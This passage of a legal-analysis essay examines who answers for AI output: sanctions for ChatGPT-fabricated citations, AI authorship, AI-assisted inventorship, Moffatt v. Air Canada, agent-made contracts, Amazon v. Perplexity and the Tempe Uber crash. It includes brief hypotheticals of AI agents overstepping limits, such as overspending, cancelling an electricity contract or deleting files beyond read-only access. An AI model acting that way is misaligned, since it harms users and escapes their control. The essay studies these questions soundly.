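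Matthew Reeves, a partner, got the citations from ChatGPT and pasted them into the motions without checking them. William Cranford, who had drafted the motions, tidied the grammar of Reeves's additions, then signed and filed both motions. William Lunsford, who ran the practice group, let Cranford put Lunsford's name on both. Lunsford had not read one and had skimmed the other, replying within about fifteen minutes that he had no changes. The motions also listed Daniel Chism and Lynette Potter, two lawyers who had not worked on them. Cranford had included Potter by mistake.

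Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She ordered them to send her decision to the clients, opponents and judges in all their other pending cases. She released Chism and Potter without penalty.

Manasco distinguished lawyers who had lent their names to the motions from lawyers whose names somebody else had used without permission. The ruling doesn't separate careful signers from careless ones, because nobody had checked the citations. A person is bound by their name on a document only if they put it there or allowed it. Chism had received the drafts by email, but nothing suggested that he had let anyone sign for him.

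Rule 11 did not apply, because it exempts motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Alabama's professional rules forbid only knowing falsehoods, and Cranford and Lunsford hadn't known that Reeves used AI. Manasco therefore relied on the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which requires bad faith or something equivalent. She found the equivalent of bad faith because they had made no effort to check, when a spot check would have exposed the problem. She also thought the modest fines in earlier cases had clearly failed to deter anyone.

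Butler Snow pointed out that its legal propositions were correct and real cases supported them. Manasco called this "a stroke of pure luck" and did not reduce the sanctions for it. Luck does help a defendant in a defamation case, because a careless accusation that proves true is not libel. But a fake citation wastes the time of the judge and the other side even if the argument is sound. Manasco added that reducing the sanctions would tempt lawyers who are already sure they are right.

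Manasco did not sanction the lawyers' firm, Butler Snow. It had warned its lawyers about AI in 2023 and required written permission to use it for research. After the fake citations came to light, it paid another firm, whose 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fakes. In *Mata*, the lawyers' firm had to share the penalty because Rule 11 holds firms responsible for their lawyers' violations except in unusual circumstances. The court's inherent power, which Manasco used, has no such provision, so she considered only what Butler Snow itself had done.

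Judge Julie Robinson was less forgiving towards people who had played a small part. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a patent case in the US District Court for the District of Kansas, five lawyers had signed two briefs. One of them, Sandeep Seth, had used ChatGPT while caring for his dying mother and aunt. Two others never opened the briefs. The local lawyer, David Cooper, read them on the day they were due but checked no citations, and a junior associate, Michael Doell, made small corrections to one brief.

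Robinson held that all five had broken Rule 11, because nobody who signs can delegate the duty to inquire. Unlike Castel, she didn't require bad faith, and American appeals courts disagree on whether it is needed. She wrote that the two who had read nothing could easily have avoided the risk, since "they did not have to sign the documents." She imposed no further penalty on Doell, whose seniors had put him in an "untenable position" by telling him not to review the substance. The others were fined $1,000 to $5,000 each, according to SC Lawyers Weekly, and $12,000 in total, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1576* (2026).

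One of Seth's prompts told ChatGPT to take the role of a judge and write an order in his favour, "with caselaw support". He and Schwartz both specified the conclusion and left ChatGPT to supply the cases, which makes invented cases more likely and gives a lawyer more reason to look them up. The blogger who keeps running a request until an accusation appears is doing something similar.

The briefs also got a real decision wrong. They cited *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan* to support admitting an expert who had misread a patent, but the court in that case had upheld the exclusion of expert evidence for much the same reason. Software that confirms a case exists won't catch this kind of error. Free Law Project, the nonprofit that published Hicks's article, makes free tools for checking AI's work against court records, but somebody still has to read the decision.

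Even so, a lawyer who signs a filing is not strictly liable for its errors. Manasco allowed for typing errors and for honest disagreement about what a case means. Castel distinguished an earlier case in which a young lawyer had signed a false complaint after relying on his client's sworn statement, which he had no reason to doubt. A lawyer who reads all twenty cases and misunderstands one should be safe under Rule 11.

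### Fake cases with no known author

In England, a judge penalised lawyers for citing invented cases even though he could not determine whether AI was to blame, as New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reported. Frederick Ayinde was suing the London Borough of Haringey, and his lawyers' written case cited five decisions that did not exist. The solicitors called them "minor citation errors". Mr Justice Ritchie referred the legal team to their regulators and ordered them to pay wasted costs, the expense their conduct had caused the other side.

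That is the clearest sign that the duty applies to the document and not to the tool used to write it. A lawyer who had invented the cases without AI, or copied them from an unreliable textbook, would have been in the same trouble.

In the High Court of Justice's *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), two senior judges then considered Ayinde's case together with another, in which a solicitor had relied on legal research that his own client had done with AI. The judges decided against contempt proceedings for either lawyer. But they said that heads of barristers' chambers and partners in law firms must take "practical and effective measures" to make sure everyone understands their duties, and that courts would ask in future whether they had done so (New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases*, 2025). This makes people who never saw the document responsible too, but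 only for how they run the office. By October 2026, the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed a hundred suspected and confirmed cases.

### Why journals refuse to list AI as an author

A lawyer who signs a brief takes the blame for its errors but gets little credit for the writing, since nobody supposes that the partner who signs wrote every word. Being listed as an author of a scientific paper is supposed to bring both blame and credit. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, requires every author to have contributed substantially to the work, helped to write or revise the paper, approved the final version, and agreed to answer for it. Someone who only approves a paper, or who contributes but won't answer for the result, is not an author under these rules.

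An AI system may well satisfy the first two conditions, but it can't satisfy the last. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, says that AI tools "cannot take responsibility for" the work, and most publishers follow it, according to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity. In Stephen Thaler's copyright case, by contrast, the court inferred from the statute as a whole that authors are human. The journals' reason would exclude some humans too, such as a brilliant collaborator who vanished before publication and refused to stand behind the results.

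The rule gives editors someone to contact when a reader finds an error. It doesn't settle who deserves credit for the work, which has become a practical question in mathematics.

### Three kinds of byline

The technical paper on the Erdős unit distance problem lists a single author, "OpenAI". The problem is an old one, and asks how many pairs among a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. When a writer for the blog Computational Complexity named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked its proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result, and that nobody should single out the people "at the end of the funnel". On that view, prompting and checking were the last small steps in a long process, and most of the credit belonged to those who built the model. The blog accepted Bubeck's objection for this paper but expected harder cases.

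The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published in June 2026 by a working group (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use. It says that credit and responsibility "continue to belong to humans within the mathematical community", and that human authors alone are responsible for the correctness of a result and for citing earlier work properly. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, and 4,445 people have signed it.

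Some mathematicians declined to sign the Declaration because they think a system that generates a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post on Silicon Reckoner, the blog of Michael Harris, who helped write the Declaration, answers that the human-authorship rule is a political statement, not a deduction from a universal concept of an author. This defence is candid, but the objectors still have a fair point about accuracy. If a model found the proof and a person only typed in the problem, a byline naming only the person misleads readers about where the idea came from.

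Dahlgren, in *The Leiden Declaration*, uses Erdős problem 1196 to show how hard it can be to decide who should be named as an author. GPT-5.4 Pro solved the problem, Liam Price wrote the prompt, and experts verified the answer. The model has the best claim to have found the proof but can't take responsibility for it, whereas the experts can, although they didn't find it. Price deserves some credit for choosing the problem, but less than most readers would assume if he were the only author listed.

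Naming a company as the author solves only part of the problem. OpenAI can publish a correction even after its researchers have left. But a mathematician who doesn't understand a lemma in the paper needs to ask someone who does, and can't tell from the company's name who that is.

### What a computer-checked proof leaves to the signer

Much of the worry about AI mathematics is that a wrong proof can look right. Proof assistants such as Lean remove most of that risk. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. If the program accepts the proof, readers don't have to trust the person or AI that produced it, so the main reason for requiring an author who answers for it is much weaker.

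The program checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so somebody still has to make sure that the statement matches the claim in the paper's title. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0, because the natural numbers include no negatives. The program will therefore accept a proof that *a* − *b* is never less than zero, but a reader who has ordinary subtraction in mind will come away believing something false. Real mistakes of this kind are harder to spot because they occur in longer definitions. The *Leiden Declaration* locates the difficulty in this translation between the computer's version of a concept and the human one.

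The signer's task is now much smaller. A proof may run to many thousands of lines while the theorem and its definitions fill a page, so a person who could never check the whole proof may be able to vouch for the page. Similarly, a citation lookup establishes that a case exists and leaves the lawyer to decide whether it supports the argument.

Two other duties in the Declaration still apply. A proof assistant can't check whether the key idea came from, say, a 1987 paper in the model's training data, and a correct proof that nobody can explain gives other mathematicians little to build on. These are reasons to want a human who has studied the proof, even when nobody doubts that it is correct.

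### One molecule out of five hundred

Under patent law, each inventor signs a declaration that they believe they are an original inventor, but signing it doesn't make them one. If the patent names the wrong people and the owner can't correct it, a court may declare the patent invalid.

An inventor must be human. Thaler had also tried to patent inventions with an AI system listed as the inventor, and he lost on that point in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The person must also have conceived the invention, which means forming in their mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". Building or testing it is not enough.

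In November 2025 the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office published *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, which replaced its guidance from February 2024. The earlier guidance used a test for deciding whether several people are joint inventors to ask whether the human's contribution was significant compared with the whole. The Office now says that this test is only for comparing people with one another. It treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or a database, and a person who works alone with one is an inventor if they conceived the invention in the ordinary sense.

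Suppose a chemist wants a drug that blocks a particular enzyme. She describes the enzyme to an AI system, which suggests 500 molecules. She picks number 212, makes it, and finds that it works.

If the chemist picked number 212 because the system had ranked it first, her claim to be the inventor is weak. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), a drug company had the idea of treating HIV with the compound AZT and sent samples to government scientists, who showed that it worked against the virus in human cells. The court held that the company's researchers had already conceived the invention and that the government scientists had mostly just confirmed it. The chemist's tests look like the government scientists' work. But in her case no person had conceived the invention before the tests, so if she isn't the inventor, no one is.

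Her lawyer would say that she formed a definite idea of the molecule and its exact structure when she chose it from the list. Read literally, the definition of conception may allow this, because it requires an idea to form in a mind and a tool has no mind. But people who learn of an invention from somebody else are not its inventors. In *In re VerHoef* (2018), a man built a harness to help his dog walk, but a vet had suggested one essential feature, a figure-eight loop. He lost his application because he had named himself as the sole inventor. If a chatbot had suggested the loop, the guidance would not let him name the chatbot as an inventor, but it leaves unclear whether he could claim the loop as his own idea.

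The chemist's claim to be an inventor gets stronger with every decision that changes the molecule or its use. If she sees that number 212 would break down in the stomach and replaces one group of atoms to prevent it, she has conceived a new molecule. If she rules out the other 499 for her own reasons and realises that number 212, which the system proposed for one disease, should treat another, she has conceived a new use. Merely choosing well from a long list is harder to classify, because the choice may take years of training but the system still generated the structure.

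This resembles Jason Allen's difficulty with his picture, though the patent office has taken a more welcoming tone than the copyright office. Examiners normally accept the inventors named in an application, so the issue is likely to come up years later, when the patent owner sues a competitor, who asks for the chemist's notebooks and prompts.

### Signing off a patch

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have a signing rule that separates credit from responsibility. Every change to the code must include a "Signed-off-by" line with a developer's name. The project introduced the rule in 2004, after the company SCO claimed that Linux contained its code. A developer who signs off agrees to the Developer Certificate of Origin, which states that they have the right to contribute the code under its open-source licence.

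The Linux kernel's documentation on AI coding assistants says that AI agents must not add the "Signed-off-by" line, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits the code must review all of it, make sure it complies with the licence, sign off in their own name and take full responsibility. The model's name and version go in a separate "Assisted-by" line.

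That second line is an honest answer to the kind of question Dahlgren asked. Kernel patches already have separate lines for people who reported a bug, tested a fix or reviewed it, so readers can see who did what without every contributor being called an "author". A mathematics paper could similarly record the model that found a proof, the person who posed the problem and the experts who vouched for the proof.

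The Certificate fits AI code less well. One of its several options is to certify that the code "was created in whole or in part by me", which is true of somebody who rewrote half of what the model produced but doubtful for somebody who accepted a patch unchanged. Another covers code received from "some other person" who has certified it, but a model is not a person and can't certify anything. A developer who only prompted and approved therefore has to read the first option broadly, and the documentation seems to assume that this is allowed.

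The promise about rights is the harder problem. A developer can read, understand and test every line of a patch and still not know whether the model reproduced it from somebody else's program, as OpenAI's models reproduced German song lyrics. LoDuca could have discovered in a few minutes that *Varghese* did not exist, but no similar search covers all the code that a model may have learned from. Even a careful developer therefore signs the promise with nearly as much uncertainty about where the code came from as a careless one.

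## Moffatt v. Air Canada: being bound by what an AI agent says or does

A lawyer or programmer who signs something an AI wrote can read it first, but when a company puts a chatbot on its website, customers see the answers before the company does. People who use an AI agent to shop may also learn about a purchase only afterward. So far, the law has given companies and users little room to blame the software.

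### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt was looking for flights after his grandmother died in November 2022. According to a chatbot on Air Canada's website, he could buy tickets at the normal price and claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. He bought the tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy excluded claims made after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to the correct policy. As Business Law Today recounts, Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

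Moffatt took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes, mostly online. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024) quotes tribunal member Christopher Rivers, who wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission" and said the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website.

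The words "separate legal entity" are Rivers's paraphrase of an argument that Air Canada had not explained, although commentators often attribute the theory to the airline. The argument would have been poor even if the chatbot had been a person, because companies are regularly held responsible for what their employees tell customers.

Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on to their detriment. Rivers found that the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). He saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was right and another wrong. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

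### An answer nobody chose

Air Canada put the chatbot on its website, and that was enough to make the chatbot's answers the airline's own statements, even though nobody there picked or approved the sentence that misled Moffatt. By contrast, Nik Richie picked the gossip he published, and Zillow's moderators picked photographs.

That did not make the airline strictly liable, since Rivers still required carelessness. But he did not explain what reasonable care would have involved, and Air Canada had given him no information about how the chatbot worked. A company that had tested its chatbot against its refund policy, found no errors and kept the results would have a better defence. It might still lose, because checking a few refund rules costs a company little, and customers spend money relying on the answers.

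The decision has limited authority. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told fellow law scholars that it came from a low-level body and analysed the problem rather superficially. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees it as a small step beyond older cases about pre-programmed tools. It may not go beyond them at all, because Moffatt used the chatbot in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it could have been an ordinary scripted program. Rivers's reasoning would apply whether or not the chatbot was scripted.

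The requirement of reasonable reliance protects companies from some claims. For example, a customer who spent an hour coaxing a chatbot into promising free flights for life could hardly say they believed the promise.

### Contracts that no person reviewed

Moffatt recovered money because a false statement had misled him, and Rivers did not decide whether a chatbot can commit a company to a contract. American states have had statutes on that subject for decades. According to Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, 49 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. The Act uses "electronic agent" for a program that can start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, reproduced in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two such programs can form a contract "even if no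 individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached.

The Act's drafters answered the usual objection, that a contract requires people who intend to make one, by saying that the intention comes from programming the machine and putting it to use. They had in mind systems like a carmaker's computer that orders parts when stock runs low. They also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and act autonomously, and left the courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

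Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* also discusses the federal E-SIGN Act, which likewise accepts contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. That condition will usually be easy to meet when a user has given a shopping agent their account and card details.

The Uniform Act does let people undo some mistakes. If a customer types 1,000 instead of 100 while ordering from a seller's automated system, and the system offers no chance to correct the number, the customer can cancel by promptly reporting the error and returning the goods unused. But this rule covers only human errors. When the buyer's software orders 1,000 by mistake, the ordinary law of mistake applies, which generally helps a buyer only if the seller had reason to notice the error or enforcing the deal would be grossly unfair.

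Deciding what a party had reason to notice is hard when both sides used software. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program had sold ether at about 250 times the going rate, and the exchange cancelled the trades. The court examined what B2C2's programmer had known and intended when he wrote the program. He had not written it to exploit other people's mistakes, so the majority held that the exchange had no right to cancel. This approach suits a program with fixed rules, but it would work less well for an agent built on a language model, because its makers know much less about how it will respond to a strange price.

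### Software is not an agent in the legal sense

In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal. A program is not a person, so the common law treats it as an instrument, like a fax machine. Agency law's definitions don't fit software either. For example, an agent has actual authority when it "reasonably believes" that the principal wishes it to act, according to Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, which reprints part of an influential summary of American law.

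If the law treats software as an instrument, the person using it can be worse off than an employer would be. Suppose the café owner tells a human assistant to spend no more than $60 on paper cups, and the assistant orders $480 worth. The assistant had no actual authority to place that order. To hold the owner to it, the seller must show apparent authority, meaning that something the owner said or did made it reasonable to believe the assistant had permission. If the seller can't, it can usually claim against the assistant instead.

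If an AI agent ignores the same limit, the order comes from the owner's account with the owner's card. The seller has no reason to think anyone else is involved, and there is no human assistant to sue. A court would probably treat the order as one the owner placed personally.

The café owner might also approve the purchase afterwards. Agency law calls this ratification, "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", as quoted in the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*. In the case it describes, a company called AC Referral sent an unlawful text message advertisement, and consumers argued that other companies had ratified the message. The court applied the rule that a company cannot ratify the act of someone who was not its agent and did not claim to be.

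Strictly, then, nobody can ratify what a program did. A court might still borrow the doctrine's limits by analogy, most importantly its knowledge requirement. Under the Restatement, ratification does not bind a person who did not know the material facts, unless they knew they lacked information and went ahead anyway. A court may infer that they did so if they knew something that would have made a reasonable person investigate.

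### Approving an order without seeing the price

Suppose the café owner asks an AI agent to order 1,000 paper cups for about $60. The agent finds insulated cups for $480 and displays a summary, "1,000 cups, white, arriving Thursday", above a button marked "approve". The owner taps the button and the agent places the order.

The seller can probably insist on being paid the $480. Its checkout page showed the price, and it never saw the agent's summary. The law of mistake is unlikely to help the owner, because $480 is a plausible price for insulated cups and gave the seller no reason to suspect an error. If the agent had ordered 1,000 cartons for a café with six tables, perhaps the seller should have asked whether the order was a mistake. In practice, the owner's best hope is the seller's returns policy.

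Now suppose the agent bought the cups first and then displayed the same summary. The owner didn't know the price, which is a material fact, so by analogy with ratification the tap should not count as consent to paying $480. But this helps the owner only if the purchase was not already binding, and under section 14 it probably was, because the owner had set the agent to work and given it the means to pay.

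The owner has a weaker excuse if the price is missing than if it is wrong. A summary that wrongly lists the cups at $60 looks complete, so the owner has no reason to check further. If there is no price, a careful reader should notice, and an owner who notices and approves anyway has taken the risk. But many people would tap the button without noticing, so a rule that assumes everyone reads the screen will be hard on them.

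The owner's better complaint is against the provider, which designed a summary without a price. Adding a line for it would have cost almost nothing, and in 1999 the drafters of the Uniform Act had recommended that sellers use confirmation screens to prevent buyers' errors. But the provider's terms may exclude liability, and under American negligence law one party to a contract often cannot recover a purely financial loss caused by the other. The owner may therefore have to pay for the cups even if the provider's design was at fault.

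### Amazon and the shopping browser

A user may want an agent to shop at a website whose owner has forbidden it. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can find and buy products. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains, the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions about where to go next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

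Before Comet's release, Amazon had warned Perplexity that its AI products did not have permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation.

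In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant away from Amazon while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), her ruling meant that an agent's access could be illegal "even where the user has granted the agent permission".

The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith's opinion describes the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, because the statute's word "whoever" refers to people and companies, and Perplexity's servers had never contacted Amazon's. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could make ordinary people criminals for browsing with AI.

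Amazon asked for a rehearing. A software industry association supported the request, complaining of "profound uncertainty about when the operator of an agentic AI tool answers" for its acts, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The association also thought the judges had overlooked evidence of how much Perplexity controlled the assistant. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

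The association has a point about the uncertainty. If Perplexity ran the browser in its own data centre, its servers would contact Amazon directly, and a court might well decide that Perplexity was accessing Amazon's computers, even though the shopper would have typed the same request and received the same cups. Ropes & Gray therefore advise AI companies to think carefully about how they build their products. That is sound advice about an anti-hacking law, which concerns who enters a computer. But where the browser runs would be a strange basis for deciding who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing, and the judges said they were not ruling on tort claims.

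They also did not decide that a user's permission is always enough, and wrote in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, in comments below McCarthy's post, asks how that affects Perplexity's customers. A shopper who sends an agent to a website that prohibits agents may be breaking a contract even if the agent buys the right cups. Goldman also compares the case with *Cartoon Network*, where the customer made the copy by pressing the button.

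Smith and Rivers both treated AI as a thing that belongs to somebody. Air Canada lost because the chatbot was part of its website, and Perplexity won because the assistant worked through the user's browser. But a shopping assistant is in some sense a tool of both the user who gives it a task and the provider whose servers control where it clicks, so calling it a tool doesn't settle which of them should be responsible for a mistake.

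### California rules out one excuse

California's AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*), which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. They cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts says some AI developers had tried that argument.

The statute does not make anybody liable, so a person who sues must still prove a claim such as negligence. The defendant may present evidence about causation, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and other people's share of the fault. If an agent deletes a client's files, its user can't use "the AI did it, not me" as a defence, but can argue that nobody could have expected an agent with read-only access to find a way to delete them.

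Those two arguments can sound similar, and defence lawyers will presumably learn to make the second, but they require the defendant to show different things. Autonomy is a fact about how the system works, and every agent has some of it. To argue that the harm was unforeseeable, a defendant must address what people knew about the system's failures, and an earlier incident or a warning in the provider's documentation can defeat the argument.

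AB 316 also leaves open how to divide a loss between the provider and the user. Neither can use the excuse, but a jury could still find one of them wholly responsible or divide the responsibility.

### The English statement

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published its view of how English law deals with unintended AI harms. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues) does not bind the courts, but lawyers expect judges to take it seriously. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises the taskforce's main conclusion as "business as usual".

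The drafters confirm that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI does, but an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. No English court has decided whether an AI can make a statement on a company's behalf, but the drafters think a company may be liable if it presents a chatbot as speaking for the company or implies that the chatbot's answers are correct. On those principles, Moffatt would probably have won in England too.

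In defamation, anyone who manually reviews an AI's output before publication risks liability as an editor. Prodigy had the same problem with its bulletin boards, where checking posts left it worse off than a company that didn't. But failing to check an AI's output may also be negligent.

When an AI causes harm by acting autonomously, the drafters would hold its developer or the business that deployed it liable unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Whether an act was foreseeable depends on the system's abilities, how much autonomy it has, and how closely somebody supervised it or should have. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* concludes that the more a system can do without people, the more likely its developer is to be liable. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026) notes, however, that developers of general-purpose models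 will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the supply chain.

Whether an agent's act was foreseeable depends a lot on how broadly a judge describes the "kind" of act. Everyone knows that shopping agents sometimes buy the wrong item, even if nobody predicted that this one would buy the café owner those particular insulated cups. Suppose instead that the agent cancels the café's electricity contract to free up money for cups. A judge could describe this as an agent exceeding its instructions, which is foreseeable, or as a shopping tool cutting off the power, which probably isn't. The drafters define AI partly by the unpredictable relationship between its inputs and outputs, so a developer can't plausibly claim to be surprised that an agent did something unexpected. But that general expectation may not make a particular harm foreseeable.

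### Who should pay for what nobody foresaw

English law generally leaves a loss with whoever suffered it if there was no fault or contractual promise. The exception is strict liability for defective products, which covers death, injury and damage to private property. Enyo Law notes that this liability currently applies to AI only when it is built into a physical product. If a household robot with a defective AI breaks its owner's window, the manufacturer may have to pay, but if a shopping agent empties the owner's bank account, the owner may have no claim against anybody.

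There are reasons to leave some losses with users, who decide to delegate a task, benefit from it, and often know best what could go wrong. A café owner who gives an agent a payment card with a $100 limit has prevented most of the damage the agent could do. But a user can't inspect the model, correct it, or learn from mistakes it made while working for thousands of other people.

When an outsider suffers the loss, the business that deployed the AI has a weaker case for making the outsider bear it. Air Canada chose to use a chatbot, knew its own refund rules and could test the chatbot's answers, while Moffatt could do none of this. If customers had to absorb such losses, the airline would have less reason to prevent them. This holds even if the airline could not have foreseen the particular error.

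The provider can spread losses most widely. Suppose that one agent purchase in 50,000 goes wrong in a way nobody could have foreseen, at an average cost of $500. Adding one cent to the price of each purchase would cover every loss:

$500 ÷ 50,000 = $0.01

Users will hardly notice paying an extra cent, but without it an unlucky user would lose $500. The provider is also the only party that can collect failure reports from all its users and repair the model.

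That calculation depends on the losses being small and regular. A company might connect the same model to a warehouse with $10 million of stock, and the provider may not know enough to price that risk. If the provider raised everyone's fees to cover such customers, café owners would subsidise warehouses. Users whose losses were fully covered might also stop setting spending limits.

Mukherjee and Chang argue for strict or no-fault liability at the level of the enterprise, with different schemes for different sectors. They reason that modern agents mix human and machine contributions too thoroughly for anyone to separate them reliably. Their example is a research agent that chooses and weighs its own sources. Their claim seems overstated for shopping. A log can record the owner's request, the pages the agent visited and the order it placed, so the parties can often see what happened even if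 they can't tell why the model chose insulated cups. The cost calculation is a better argument for their proposal. "Enterprise" could mean either the business that deployed an AI or the provider that built it, and the calculation also helps choose between them.

American law caps a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, so card companies bear most of the loss and have a strong reason to detect fraud. A similar cap for consumers whose agents make mistakes is a possible compromise, because it would leave consumers some reason to be careful. The existing cap probably doesn't cover those mistakes, because the cardholder gave the agent the card details voluntarily.

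Businesses can already divide these risks by contract, and the English drafters expect contracts to remain the main way to do this. A café owner cannot realistically negotiate with an AI company, so the provider's standard terms will often determine who pays for the cups, unless the law overrides those terms.

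## The Tempe crash: people who monitor or approve without real control

A café owner who must approve every purchase can stop a bad order only if they read the screen. Uber similarly relied on human attention when it tested self-driving cars in Arizona. In 2018 one of those cars killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking down at a phone, and prosecutors charged the driver but not the company.

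### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car was approaching at 45 miles per hour. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and the system and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, then variously as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay braking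 for a second at that point, in case of a false alarm, and not to use emergency braking if it could no longer prevent the crash. Vasquez was supposed to step in. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking system to avoid radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggest that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards it for nearly a third of the trip, including 26.5 seconds without a break on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road that night. She looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted this.

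The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the investigators calculated that a driver who braked hard within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. They estimated that Vasquez, if attentive, would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react.

Investigators named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision had contributed. A camera in the car pointed at the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber had already caught 18 drivers using their phones between April 2017 and February 2018, and had retrained nine and fired nine. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars.

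### One defendant

The NTSB does not assign legal fault, so that decision fell to prosecutors. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had once worked with Uber on a safety campaign, so it passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest (Jones Day, 2019). The Yavapai prosecutor, Polk (2019), concluded in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons, but one guess is that she found no senior manager whose conduct amounted to a crime. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen.

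Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme soon after the crash (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, adds that the offence was an "undesignated felony", which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

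### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human nearest an automated system can similarly protect its reputation by absorbing the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over what happened. Elish opens with the Tempe crash, which she wrote about before prosecutors charged Vasquez.

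One of her main examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full. Plant managers had also put off dealing with a pipe that had been causing trouble for weeks. Newspapers blamed "human error", meaning the operators' errors.

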